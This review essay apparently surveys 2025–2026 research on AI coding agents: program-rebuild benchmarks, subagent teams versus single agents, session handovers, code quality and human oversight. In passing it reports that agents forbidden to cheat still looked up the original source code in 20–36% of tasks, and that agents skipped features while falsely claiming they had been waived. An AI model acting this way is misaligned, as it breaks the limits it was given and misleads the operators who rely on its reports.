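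Scores rose quickly. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task one week after the launch. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists more recent results of 79 to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 84 to 93% for Claude Mythos 5. These are probably shares of tests passed, not programs completed, and according to the original paper, a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. Fable 5's safety filters block the tasks.

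The score of zero from May is out of date, though it's unclear exactly what the new figures measure. The May result came from agents that spent a few dollars on each program and couldn't see their scores as they worked.

### How much the models remembered

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so the models have probably seen much of the original code in training. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Memorisation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped.

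On ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues made the models write in a different programming language from the original, so that they couldn't reproduce its code from memory. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but the three OpenAI models improved by 4.2% each. This is a rough test of memorisation, because a model that has memorised how a program is organised can use that knowledge in any language, and the new language may be one the model handles better.

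The agents did use the source code when they could get it. In another trial, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them that cheating was forbidden. A panel of AI judges found violations in 20 to 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain.

Memory is a particular problem for the comparison with human time. Epoch AI's figure of 2 to 17 weeks is for an engineer who doesn't have the code. An engineer who had read gotree's source a year earlier might need much less time, even if they couldn't remember any line exactly.

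### Whether a rebuilt program is a long task

A reader's comment under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced MirrorCode, objected that the programs are essentially collections of standard, separate functions with little architecture, so most of the tasks break down into small pieces of the size that language models are good at. The same suspicion led to the decomposed time horizon in the spring.

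The figures for gotree are compatible with it. An even split of 80 to 680 hours over 40 commands gives 2 to 17 hours per command. METR estimated the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so a typical command would be within reach or close to it. But the commands must share some code, such as the part that reads the input, and somebody has to write that first. Once that code exists, an agent can work on one command without thinking about the other 39.

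Epoch AI replies in part that an agent can't translate the program piece by piece because it never sees the pieces, so it has to invent a structure for the whole program. Vetto similarly argues that an agent must keep a model of the program in mind and revise it over a long run as it discovers more. Both are right that the original's output doesn't reveal its design, but neither shows that passing the tests requires a good design.

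ProgramBench provides some evidence that it isn't. Yang and colleagues compared the original programs with the rebuilt versions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The rebuilt versions had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the originals. They had 10 to 29% as many functions, depending on the model. The agents had mostly put all their code into one or a few files, and much of it worked.

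A program of 1,173 lines fits easily into a context window. An agent doesn't need to divide programs this small carefully into modules or keep good notes, so its success is weak evidence for or against splitting projects into short tasks. The larger MirrorCode programs are more informative, because an agent can't reread all of the code at every step.

Having the original program also makes it much easier to decide what to build. Yang and colleagues compare running it to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. Running the program gives an answer within seconds, the answer is correct by definition, and the requirements never change. In an ordinary month-long project, a programmer might wait two days for an answer and then find that the customer wanted something else.

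Every model failed on the large programs partly because of the scoring, so these failures don't settle whether rebuilding a program is just a series of short tasks. Suppose a program consists entirely of unrelated commands, and an agent has a 98% chance of getting each one exactly right. It would get all 40 commands of one program right 45% of the time, but all 200 commands of a larger one less than 2% of the time. The larger program would look nearly impossible even though it splits perfectly into short tasks, and failed attempts would still pass most of the tests, much as they did on MirrorCode.

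The parts of large programs may also depend more on one another. On ProgramBench, all the models did better on simple utilities such as fzf, which searches lists, than on FFmpeg or PHP. PHP is an interpreter, which is harder to write one feature at a time because its features interact. For example, a function can contain a loop that calls the function again. So the failures could come from length, chance or interactions between parts, and an overall solve rate can't separate the three.

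The rebuilding tests show that agents can nearly complete some several-week projects without human help. This is useful because companies have many old programs they would like to replace. But the gotree result does not establish a one-month horizon, and neither would an agent fixing 167 separate bugs.

### What a fairer test would need

The easiest way to improve the test would be to interrupt the agent. Researchers could give one model the same MirrorCode program and total budget under two conditions. In the first, it would work as it does now, with compaction. In the second, they would wipe the conversation after every few hours of work and leave only the code, with no summary or notes. If the agent did equally well both ways, its accumulated understanding would matter little for that program, and the work could be split into successive sessions. If it did much worse after the wipes, the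 rebuild would depend on something the agent retains beyond the code. A third condition that allowed notes would show how much of that can be preserved in writing.

That would still leave the original program as a guide. A test of ordinary development would have to start from an incomplete request, with a person or a simulated customer who answers questions slowly and sometimes changes the requirements. Hidden tests could still score the result, but they would have to accept different reasonable designs, so they could not require the exact output that makes MirrorCode easy to score. Somebody would also have to write new projects that are not in any model's training data and time people on them, at a cost of at least a month's wages per attempt.

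Cursor's database experiment in July partly tested whether agents can build a program without a product manager to answer their questions. The agents had no finished copy of SQLite to run for answers, but they did have an unusually complete manual.

FrontierSWE, a benchmark that Proximal published on its blog in 2026, also has the problem to some extent. Yang and colleagues list it among the works with a few tasks or case studies that touch on recreating programs. To test whether projects can be split into short tasks, those tasks need a separate score from any in which the agent has to decide what to build.

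## Autumn 2026: Controlled comparisons of one agent with many

Two studies from October and November 2026 gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team, a comparison that the compiler and database projects lacked. In both, using subagents improved the average result only a little and cost up to almost four times as much, though it helped more on some of the larger and harder programs. The November study also split one agent's work into successive sessions, which helped about as much as subagents did for the same money.

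### Subagents on and off

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested three products on 354 programming tasks, each once with subagents switched on and once with them off. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Code on Opus 5 and Kimi Code on Kimi K3. Each product had the same model, prompt and time limit both times. With subagents on, the main agent decided whether to start any and what to give them. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780 at list prices.

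A hundred of the tasks were single bug reports from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The others needed much more code. In RepoZero, agents translate libraries into another language. In NL2Repo, they write a Python library from a specification, and in ProgramBench, they rebuild a program without its source code. The longest tasks came from *LoopsBench* (2026), which divides each of its 112 tasks into units that depend on one another and keeps testing the finished units while the agent adds later ones. In the original LoopsBench trials, the best combination of model and working method completed 25% of the tasks.

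The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tests passed when subagents were on. The benchmarks below the bug reports are ordered from the smallest programs to the largest.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 | −9.3 |
| RepoZero | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 | −8.3 |
| NL2Repo | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 | 0.0 |
| ProgramBench | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
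| LoopsBench | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 | +4.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that subagents help more on larger programs. The averages fit this conclusion better than the results for individual products do. Nearly all of the loss on RepoZero comes from Claude Code, and the gain on ProgramBench comes from Codex. Claude Code and Kimi Code worked for about 40 minutes per ProgramBench task and passed under 2% of the tests with or without subagents, so their results there are weak evidence about splitting. LoopsBench is the only benchmark on which all three products improved, and its tasks come already divided into units, which leaves the main agent less to decide. With subagents, Claude Code completed six of the 28 LoopsBench tasks instead of two, Codex completed seven instead of six, and Kimi Code completed seven both times.

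Each product attempted each task only once per setting, so the results depend partly on luck. Codex fixed 71 of the 100 bugs with subagents and 71 without, but it fixed nine only with subagents and nine only without. Li and colleagues take such cases as a sign that subagents extend what an agent can do, but a second attempt without subagents might have fixed just as many new bugs. The two settings gave the same result on 82 of the 100 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian found 83% agreement when the same agent repeated METR's tasks.

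Subagents multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the product. Codex used 24 million tokens per completed task with them and 8 million without. Subagents also increased the average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Among the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without subagents, the run with subagents was faster in only 28%, and at least a fifth faster in 13%.

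### Twenty subagents and a missed deadline

Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent first ran the original program to see how it behaved, then wrote the parts that all the commands share: a file reader, a dispatcher that calls the right command, and a build script. After 17.5 minutes, it assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, which all started within 11 seconds. Each subagent had its own source files, a description of the shared interface, and instructions to compare its output with the original program's.

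The main agent then waited for the whole batch to finish. It assumed that a subagent could run for two hours, three times as long as the entire task. Two subagents reported back, at minutes 22 and 27, but the main agent did nothing with their results. The other 18 were still working at the deadline. Five of them had saved some code, so the program compiled, but several commands were missing and the main agent never began its planned integration and testing. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

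The division was reasonable, since each command could be written separately once the shared code existed. But the main agent had no way to collect each command as it was finished, whereas Carlini's compiler agents merged their work after every task. It also had no estimate of how much time to reserve for combining the commands.

Li and colleagues had annotators read all 1,062 runs that had subagents available, alongside the matching runs without subagents. The annotators found 804 coordination failures across 650 runs.

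| What went wrong | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing files and merging | 33.2% | Several agents change the same or related files (26.5%) |
| Managing subagents once they have started | 29.0% | Work starts, ends or arrives at the wrong time (20.6%) |
| Dividing and assigning the work | 28.5% | Side tasks use up the time that essential work needs (20.6%) |
| Passing on context | 9.3% | A replacement repeats earlier work without its findings (3.1%) |

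The seqtk run belongs in the second row. In one poorly divided run, 17 subagents studied how a log viewer behaved, but none was told to write any of its code. The main agent ran out of time while planning it, and the result passed 0 of 785 tests.

Context accounts for under a tenth of the failures, although Yan's warnings about unstated decisions suggest it would be the biggest problem. Cases where two agents lacked an agreed interface make up only 0.6%. Most of the other failures look preventable with better tools, for example by giving each agent its own copy of the code or telling the main agent how much time is left. However, the count probably understates the context problem, because these tasks come with a specification or a program to copy, and because nobody can tell which parts wouldn't have fitted together when a run stops before integration. The count also includes harmless failures,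 such as one where the main agent waited needlessly until the deadline although its finished program passed every test.

Subagents helped in some runs. Kimi Code rebuilt a text-extraction library in 468 seconds instead of 734 because eight subagents handled packaging and checks while the main agent wrote the core algorithm. In other successful runs, little of the benefit came from dividing the work. For example, Codex's main agent and one of its subagents each wrote a full replacement for the same game program, and the main agent combined the better parts. The combined version passed 292 of 391 tests, while the version Codex wrote without subagents didn't compile.

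### Where to cut

How often agents interfere with each other's work depends partly on where the work is divided. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested divisions that run through connected code. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents had to add different features to the same open-source program. The features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions changed the same code in conflicting ways. The agents could exchange messages, but they worked on separate copies and couldn't see each other's changes.

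When two agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote one feature, their combined code worked in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent that wrote both features. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but had no significant effect on success. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but they often failed to agree on what the code there should do. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had explained its plan clearly and the other carried on as if it hadn't. So giving agents a way to talk to each other isn't enough, though Conway's argument might suggest it is. The experiment used models from 2025 with no orchestrator, so it is better evidence about where not to split a program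 than about what current agents can do.

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, June 2026) describes Co-Coder, a system that looks for a better way to divide a program among agents. A model first writes a blueprint listing each planned file's functions and classes and the other files it will use. Co-Coder turns the blueprint into a graph in which two files are more strongly linked if one uses many names that the other defines. It makes a separate job of each utility file that much of the program relies on, and gives one agent all the files that combine the program's parts. A clustering algorithm then groups the remaining files so that strongly linked files stay together. An agent can start on a file as soon as the files it depends on are ready.

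Co-Coder tries to minimise

T = W + α · C,

where W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that has to happen in order, C is the total strength of the links that cross between agents, and α sets how much a crossing costs. Suppose that four files take ten minutes each, the second builds on the first, the fourth builds on the third, and each of these links costs eight minutes if it crosses between agents. One agent needs 40 minutes. Two agents that each take a linked pair need 20. With four agents the total rises to 36, because the linked files still have to wait for each other and both links now cross.

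The trial used 28 small Python projects and one of OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-5 mini. Co-Coder raised the share of tests passed from a single agent's 56.8% to 68.1% on the easier of two benchmarks, and from 20.1% to 34.1% on the harder one. It took about half the time and cost roughly a third less. Giving each file its own agent cost 44 to 60% more than using a single agent and raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Claude Code's built-in agent teams, running the same model, passed fewer tests than the single agent on both benchmarks.

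Multiple agents running the same model therefore did much better or slightly worse than one agent, depending on how the system divided and scheduled the work. This supports Parnas's view that the designer's choice matters as much as the program. But the projects averaged about 240 lines on one benchmark and 2,400 on the other, and the model was weak by late-2026 standards. One model also drew up the blueprint in advance for every method, so the experiment didn't divide the design work. If nearly every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and the work becomes sequential.

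### What subagents add at equal cost

In November, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared one agent with a team on 30 random tasks from each of NL2Repo and ProgramBench. Codex attempted the tasks alone and then with permission to use up to 20 subagents. The researchers scored copies of the code saved every five minutes during each run, so they could compare the two setups at any given time or cost as well as at the end of the run.

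| | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost of subagent runs relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

These gains of about 1 to 5 points are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. On ProgramBench, two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and repeating the comparison changed which setup came out ahead on a third of the tasks. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single task.

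For the same money, a single agent did as well as an agent with subagents, or better. After spending $3 per ProgramBench task, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone passed 68% of the tests, while the runs with subagents hadn't yet passed any. Even when the subagents used a cheaper model, the runs ended with lower scores than the single agent on both benchmarks.

Subagents produced an early lead on NL2Repo, with 47% of tests passed after five minutes compared with 17% for one agent. NL2Repo's hidden tests check each module separately, so a module's tests can pass as soon as it is finished. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until the file that connects the modules exists. With subagents, the main agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 minutes when it worked alone, and it had no early lead.

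### Checking instead of dividing

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more with the hard tasks. To find out why, Lyu and colleagues ran 16 hard tasks, on which subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points. They note that a different team system, by Samway and colleagues, gained most on easy tasks.

The extra points could hardly have come from dividing the coding among agents, because this model's subagents wrote almost none of the code. In one full set of runs on the random ProgramBench tasks, only 2 of 331 subagents wrote any part of the program. The main agent mostly had them run the original program and report how it behaved.

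Single agents did too little checking. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs by hand, and all of them ended soon after the agent's own check passed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent never tested its program with a working database. The researchers then told a single agent to try out every part of the original program before writing code and to check each behaviour before finishing. If subagents helped mainly by checking more, this instruction alone should produce much of the gain.

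| | One agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction produced most of the average gain and raised costs by 50%, whereas subagents raised them by 275%. On atlas, a tool for managing database structures, the score rose from 47% to 75% with the instruction and to 77% with subagents. But a few tasks like atlas account for most of the average gain. The median gain was only 1.3 points from the instruction, compared with 4.9 from subagents.

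Lyu and colleagues think the gain shrank with newer models because those models check more on their own. GPT-6.1 Sol, working alone, ran for an average of 67 minutes before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. It reached 88% on atlas, which left little room for subagents to improve the score.

That explanation doesn't cover all the tasks. Much of the decline comes from six tasks outside the random sample, where the average gain fell from 15 points to 3. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The newer model's subagents wrote much of the code, so they may have begun to help by sharing the programming. But on quinn, a networking library, a module written by one subagent made every connection wait 30 seconds, and the team scored 28 points lower than a single agent. Most tasks had only one run per setup,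 so it is too early to call this a trend.

The checking instruction also requires a program to compare with, which most projects don't have. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to check every example in the written specification, and its score fell on all four. Subagents raised the score on three of the tasks by 6 to 10 points.

Teams of agents don't always check more than a single agent does. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent divided a small programming job among eight coding agents. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. In a group of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, treating 27 of the sepsis patients at $4,000 each and discharging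 everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to favour.

The teams' programs missed far more cases than a single agent's. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with two Opus models. With two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. The teams ran the complete program on real data less often, noticed missed cases less often, and were less likely to act on them. These three differences statistically explained 84% of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, the gap was 3 to 17 points and the same behaviour explained it less clearly.

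Unlike the subagents on ProgramBench, whose job was to check, these coders each had a module to write, and none was responsible for the result. Srinivasan and colleagues found that reviews and a group chat didn't reliably help. It worked best to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. The cheaper programs met the other goal better, so they weren't necessarily bad code. But if an orchestrator assigns only modules, there may be nobody checking what the finished program does.

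### Long runs and divided code

Lyu and colleagues also studied what subagents add when no agent may stop early. Whenever an agent declared its work finished, it received a message to continue. They chose three hard ProgramBench tasks: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the Solidity language. In these runs, the main agent was told to use subagents aggressively and give each its own module.

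The team was clearly better on delta. With $260 spent on GPT-5.6 Sol in each setup, the team passed 84% of the tests and the single agent passed 75%. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its code in one file, while the team's final version had 22 files. Lyu and colleagues suggest that dividing the code into modules made it easier to keep improving.

This is the least certain of their explanations, because they observed the structure of the code but didn't vary it separately. On lightningcss, the single agent also wrote one file, yet the two setups ended with nearly the same score. In the first hour, the delta team compared 74 of 85 features with the original, while the single agent compared 31. Broad checking might therefore explain the team's lead just as well as modular code does. Telling a single agent to divide the program the same way, without subagents, produced at most a quarter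 of the team's lead after four hours.

On solar, the team ended with 46% and the single agent with 66%. The team's main agent had added a check that wrongly rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, which occurs in every import line. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the mistake. The mistake explains only part of the gap. Two further team runs also ended below the single agent, at 54% and 57%, mostly because of features that had never worked. With Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, by contrast, the team beat the single agent by 91.5% to 81.3%, at 1.6 times the cost.

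When a team of agents built an interpreter for the Lua language, the main agent wrote the core and had nine subagents write one standard library each. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had provided it. This gap, which is consistent with Conway's law, accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent passed and the team failed.

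### Splitting over time

An agent can also get a fresh start without working in parallel. Lyu and colleagues took a single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours, when its score was rising only slowly, and continued the work in two ways. In one, the agent kept its conversation, which Codex condensed when it grew too long. In the other, the researchers cleared the conversation every three hours, and a new session continued from the existing code.

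They tried this on all three programs with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The fresh sessions were ahead after the first hour in all six comparisons, though by only 0.3 to 0.7 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. Five of the six pairs finished close together. The exception was delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent that kept its old conversation had only syntax highlighting left on its list, so it checked nothing else for the first hour, and it passed no additional tests in the next six hours. Fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wider range of options, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. At a total cost of $153, two chains of fresh sessions had reached 89% and 92%, a team working from scratch 90%, and the agent that kept its conversation 82.5%.

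Fresh sessions also found the mistake in solar. Four new sessions took over the team's broken program, and all of them ran into the faulty check within 4 to 38 minutes and went on to correct it. They wrote their own multi-line test programs, while the original agent had kept rerunning its stored one-line tests. Naur thought newcomers would do worse because they lacked the first team's understanding, but in this case it helped that they hadn't inherited the team's habits.

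When Lyu and colleagues restarted from the same code with a team of agents, the score rose sooner than with a chain of single sessions, but at equal cost it ended no higher. This is the best evidence so far for treating splitting across parallel agents differently from splitting over time. To split work across parallel agents, an orchestrator has to find pieces that don't depend on each other, fix the interfaces in advance and join the results, and every subagent uses tokens to learn about the project. Splitting over time only requires that the next session can continue from the code and notes. Successive sessions look like the better default for a project that can wait. Parallel agents are worth paying for when calendar time matters or when the pieces are independent.

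The experiment also comes close to the memory-wiping test that MirrorCode still lacks, and clearing the conversation set the projects back very little. But the new sessions took over programs that mostly worked, and they could still run the original program to find out what was missing. Nobody cleared the conversation early on, while the agent was deciding how to structure the code. An inherited structure may also be hard to change. On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, both the fresh sessions and the resumed one stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points below the team at equal cost.

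Most of the runs in these studies lasted under an hour, and the longest took about two days. A chain in the November study had only four sessions, whereas the C compiler needed nearly 2,000. If each handover lost 1% of what later sessions needed to know, 96% would remain after four handovers and 13% after 200. A four-session experiment could easily miss a loss that would ruin a months-long project if later sessions couldn't recover the knowledge from the code or the tests.

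## 2025 to 2026: Design, upkeep and the work left to people

Most of the large programs that agents have built came with something to check each piece against, such as a set of tests or an older program to copy. Work on a lasting product often has no such guide. Somebody has to decide what the program should do, choose a structure that can survive later changes, and judge whether each piece is good enough to keep. Since 2025, several groups have measured how well agents do this work. The share that people still have to do limits how much time splitting a project can save.

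### Code that passes its tests and still needs work

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 jobs from two large open-source projects. The jobs had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent never saw, 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found that none was ready for a maintainer to merge into the project's main code.

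| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the core functionality were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, though four passing submissions are too few to be sure. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a passing submission, a third of the average time for a whole job. It thought agents probably do need tidy, documented code, since such code seems useful to anyone working on a large project.

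METR (2026) followed this up by having four maintainers from three projects review 296 bug fixes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had previously accepted, without telling the reviewers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which means a rate of 34% counted as half the human level. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

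The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so badly written code was already becoming less of a problem in 2025.

METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a review. But if agents need that feedback, somebody has to read the code and give it. The jobs were also small, as the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and people had decided long before how each project was organised. In a new project, someone has to choose the structure before anyone can write code that fits it.

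### Programs that keep changing

A program structure that suits today's requirements may not suit later ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep building on their own design choices as requirements are added. An agent writes a program from a description, then receives further descriptions one at a time, each asking for something new. Every step starts in a fresh session. The descriptions specify only the program's behavior, so the agent has to choose the structure itself. The benchmark has 36 of these problems, with 196 steps in total, and uses hidden tests to score each step.

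In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python code. The next step adds two languages, later steps add smarter matching and automatic corrections, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through its first version has to rewrite much of it twice.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without failing a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test on 14.8% of the steps. This figure is low partly because each step repeats the tests from earlier steps, so old mistakes count again. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for new requirements on 28.1% of the steps, and all the tests for behaviour spelled out in the descriptions on 66.8%. So it usually delivered the main feature but missed some less obvious cases. Across all the models, the share of steps with the main features right fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5%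 at the end, while the cost per step more than doubled.

The code also got messier. Orlanski and colleagues measured what they call erosion, the tendency to keep adding to functions that are already complicated. They give each function a mass,

mass = C · √L,

where L is its number of lines and C its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with C above 10.

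Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones total 200, so erosion is 50%. If an agent implements a feature by adding 44 lines and ten paths to the large function, its mass rises to 360 and erosion to 64%. If the agent writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 43%.

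The agents mostly did the former. Erosion rose in 77% of their runs and averaged 68%, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. It grew by 2.6 percentage points per step, about five times as fast as in a typical human project. Comparing these growth rates isn't quite fair, because each benchmark step adds a whole feature, while a single change to an open-source project may touch only a few lines.

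One of the paper's experiments counts against the idea that messy code caused the failures. When told to avoid a list of bad habits, GPT-5.5 produced code with 21% erosion instead of 49%, but its share of perfect steps fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other OpenAI models also wrote much cleaner code without getting more steps perfect. Three to eight steps may be too few for poor structure to do much harm, or the agents may have failed mainly because they had no tests to show them what they had missed, as on ProgramBench.

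The benchmark also has no run in which the agent keeps its conversation, and no people attempted the problems, so it can't show how much the fresh sessions hurt performance or how well a human relay would have done. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, agents worked almost as well on their own code as on human code, as long as tests had confirmed the earlier work. The two results are consistent if agents can build on their own code when somebody has checked it but struggle when it contains unnoticed mistakes.

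Benchmarks such as SWE-EVO and SWE-CI also follow software through a series of changes, but Orlanski and colleagues point out that these benchmarks start from code that people designed. On EvoClaw, another such benchmark, agents' pass rates fell from 80% to 38% over chains drawn from 98 milestones. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the SlopCodeBench trials, so its scores are better evidence of where agents fail than of how often they fail now.

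### Ten Linux utilities from a checklist

A more careful way of splitting the work gave better results in September. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their manuals. The finished programs ranged from 412 lines for tac, which prints a file's lines in reverse order, to 19,582 for the text viewer less. A person directed the work, and the main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

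An agent first turned the manual into a checklist with one entry for each documented behaviour, and wrote tests for each. It then wrote a description of the program's structure and a plan, which a separate critic compared with the checklist. Coding went one entry at a time, and fresh subagents handled entries that didn't depend on each other. Each subagent was given only the instructions and code it needed. When all the tests passed, new agents with empty conversations looked for missing features and security flaws, and sent the program back until they approved it.

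Shafique and colleagues fuzz-tested the new programs and the originals, feeding both large amounts of random input. They found 19 distinct crashes and hangs in the human versions and 5 in the agents' versions. Four of those five also occurred in the human versions, three of them because both relied on the same faulty libraries. The fifth came from a slow algorithm in ptx, an indexing tool much like Parnas's example from 1972. The agents' version ran for over ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks.

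But fuzz testing detects only crashes and hangs, and a program that does less has fewer ways to crash. The agents' version of the command shell dash avoided one crash because it rejects a rare construct that the original tries to process, and their file-transfer program silently drops accented letters typed at its prompt. So the count is good evidence that the pieces were robust, but not that the programs were complete.

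Completeness was the harder problem. At one stage, `less` accepted eleven options that had no effect, although it passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, and four rounds of audits missed the fault. The new version of `make`, a tool that builds other programs, passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits, yet it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers then tried it on the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, which exposed many missing features. Adding them took about another week.

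The checklist had divided the work into sensible pieces, and agents completed most of them. But the agents that wrote the tests and those that did the audits worked from the same manual and checklist, so their checks shared the same gaps. Building the Linux kernel worked as a check because it did not come from the checklist. Shafique and colleagues concluded that checking, not writing code, limited the larger programs.

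### Putting a project's knowledge in writing

Carlini's compiler agents left progress notes for later sessions, and Cursor's agents kept design documents. A project can also have decision records, which list the chosen design, the rejected alternatives and the reasons, so that a later agent doesn't try a rejected design again. Repository rules are instructions, kept with the code, that an agent reads at the start of every session.

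The utilities came with nearly all of this, and Shafique and colleagues tested whether it was enough to let someone change a program later. They asked an agent to replace the faulty pattern-matching library in ptx. The agent followed the same written workflow and finished in about 15 minutes. It also found that the new library lacked a syntax that two of the program's options need, and asked the operator what to do. The researchers think future staff will be able to maintain such programs without knowing how they work inside, which is the opposite of what Naur argued. One change to a program of about 1,600 lines is weak evidence for the researchers' view, especially since an agent can read a program of this size in full.

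Written plans also failed in the same project. The plan for `less` correctly stated that several options needed a way to scroll in small steps, but no agent wrote it. Agents sometimes skipped a feature because they said it had been waived, when neither the plan nor the operator had waived it. Many unclear points in the manuals came up only during coding, when two features interacted, so the plan couldn't have settled them. An agent has to consult the right line at the right moment, so a project of this kind can lose knowledge even when every document is in place, and Naur's compiler team failed in much the same way.

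METR's 2025 trial gives similar evidence. The two projects have clear, public standards, and METR was confident that the jobs needed no private knowledge. Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's submissions still fell short of the standards for documentation and formatting. Newer models follow instructions better, but the trial shows that a newcomer can read a written rule and still not apply it. People often treat this as the same problem as not knowing the rule, which writing it down does solve.

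When a program can check a rule, the project doesn't have to rely on the agent to follow it. An automatic check can reject badly formatted code every time, and Cursor similarly uses a compiler to check links between code and design documents. A rule such as "put new logic where the next person would look for it" has no such check. Orlanski and colleagues also asked agents to write a plan before coding at each step. All three models tested wrote less tangled code but completed fewer steps perfectly, and their code still got worse as the steps went on.

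More documents aren't always better either. Shafique and colleagues wrote their own narrow instructions instead of using a general-purpose set, because irrelevant text takes up room in the context window and can mislead a model. A years-long project will collect far more records than an agent should read before a small change, and choosing the relevant ones requires some understanding of the project. Neither the utilities nor SlopCodeBench tested this selection. The researchers also didn't repeat a project without its written records, so nobody can calculate how much the records contributed.

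### What the person in charge does

In the utilities project, the operator mainly made decisions. When the manual omitted a detail or contradicted itself, an agent proposed an answer and the operator chose. Sometimes the manual, the public tests and the original program all conflicted. The agents weren't allowed to run the original, so the operator ran it and decided which behaviour to follow. The researchers also wrote the rules for the agents, tested the programs by hand, and had the idea of building the Linux kernel.

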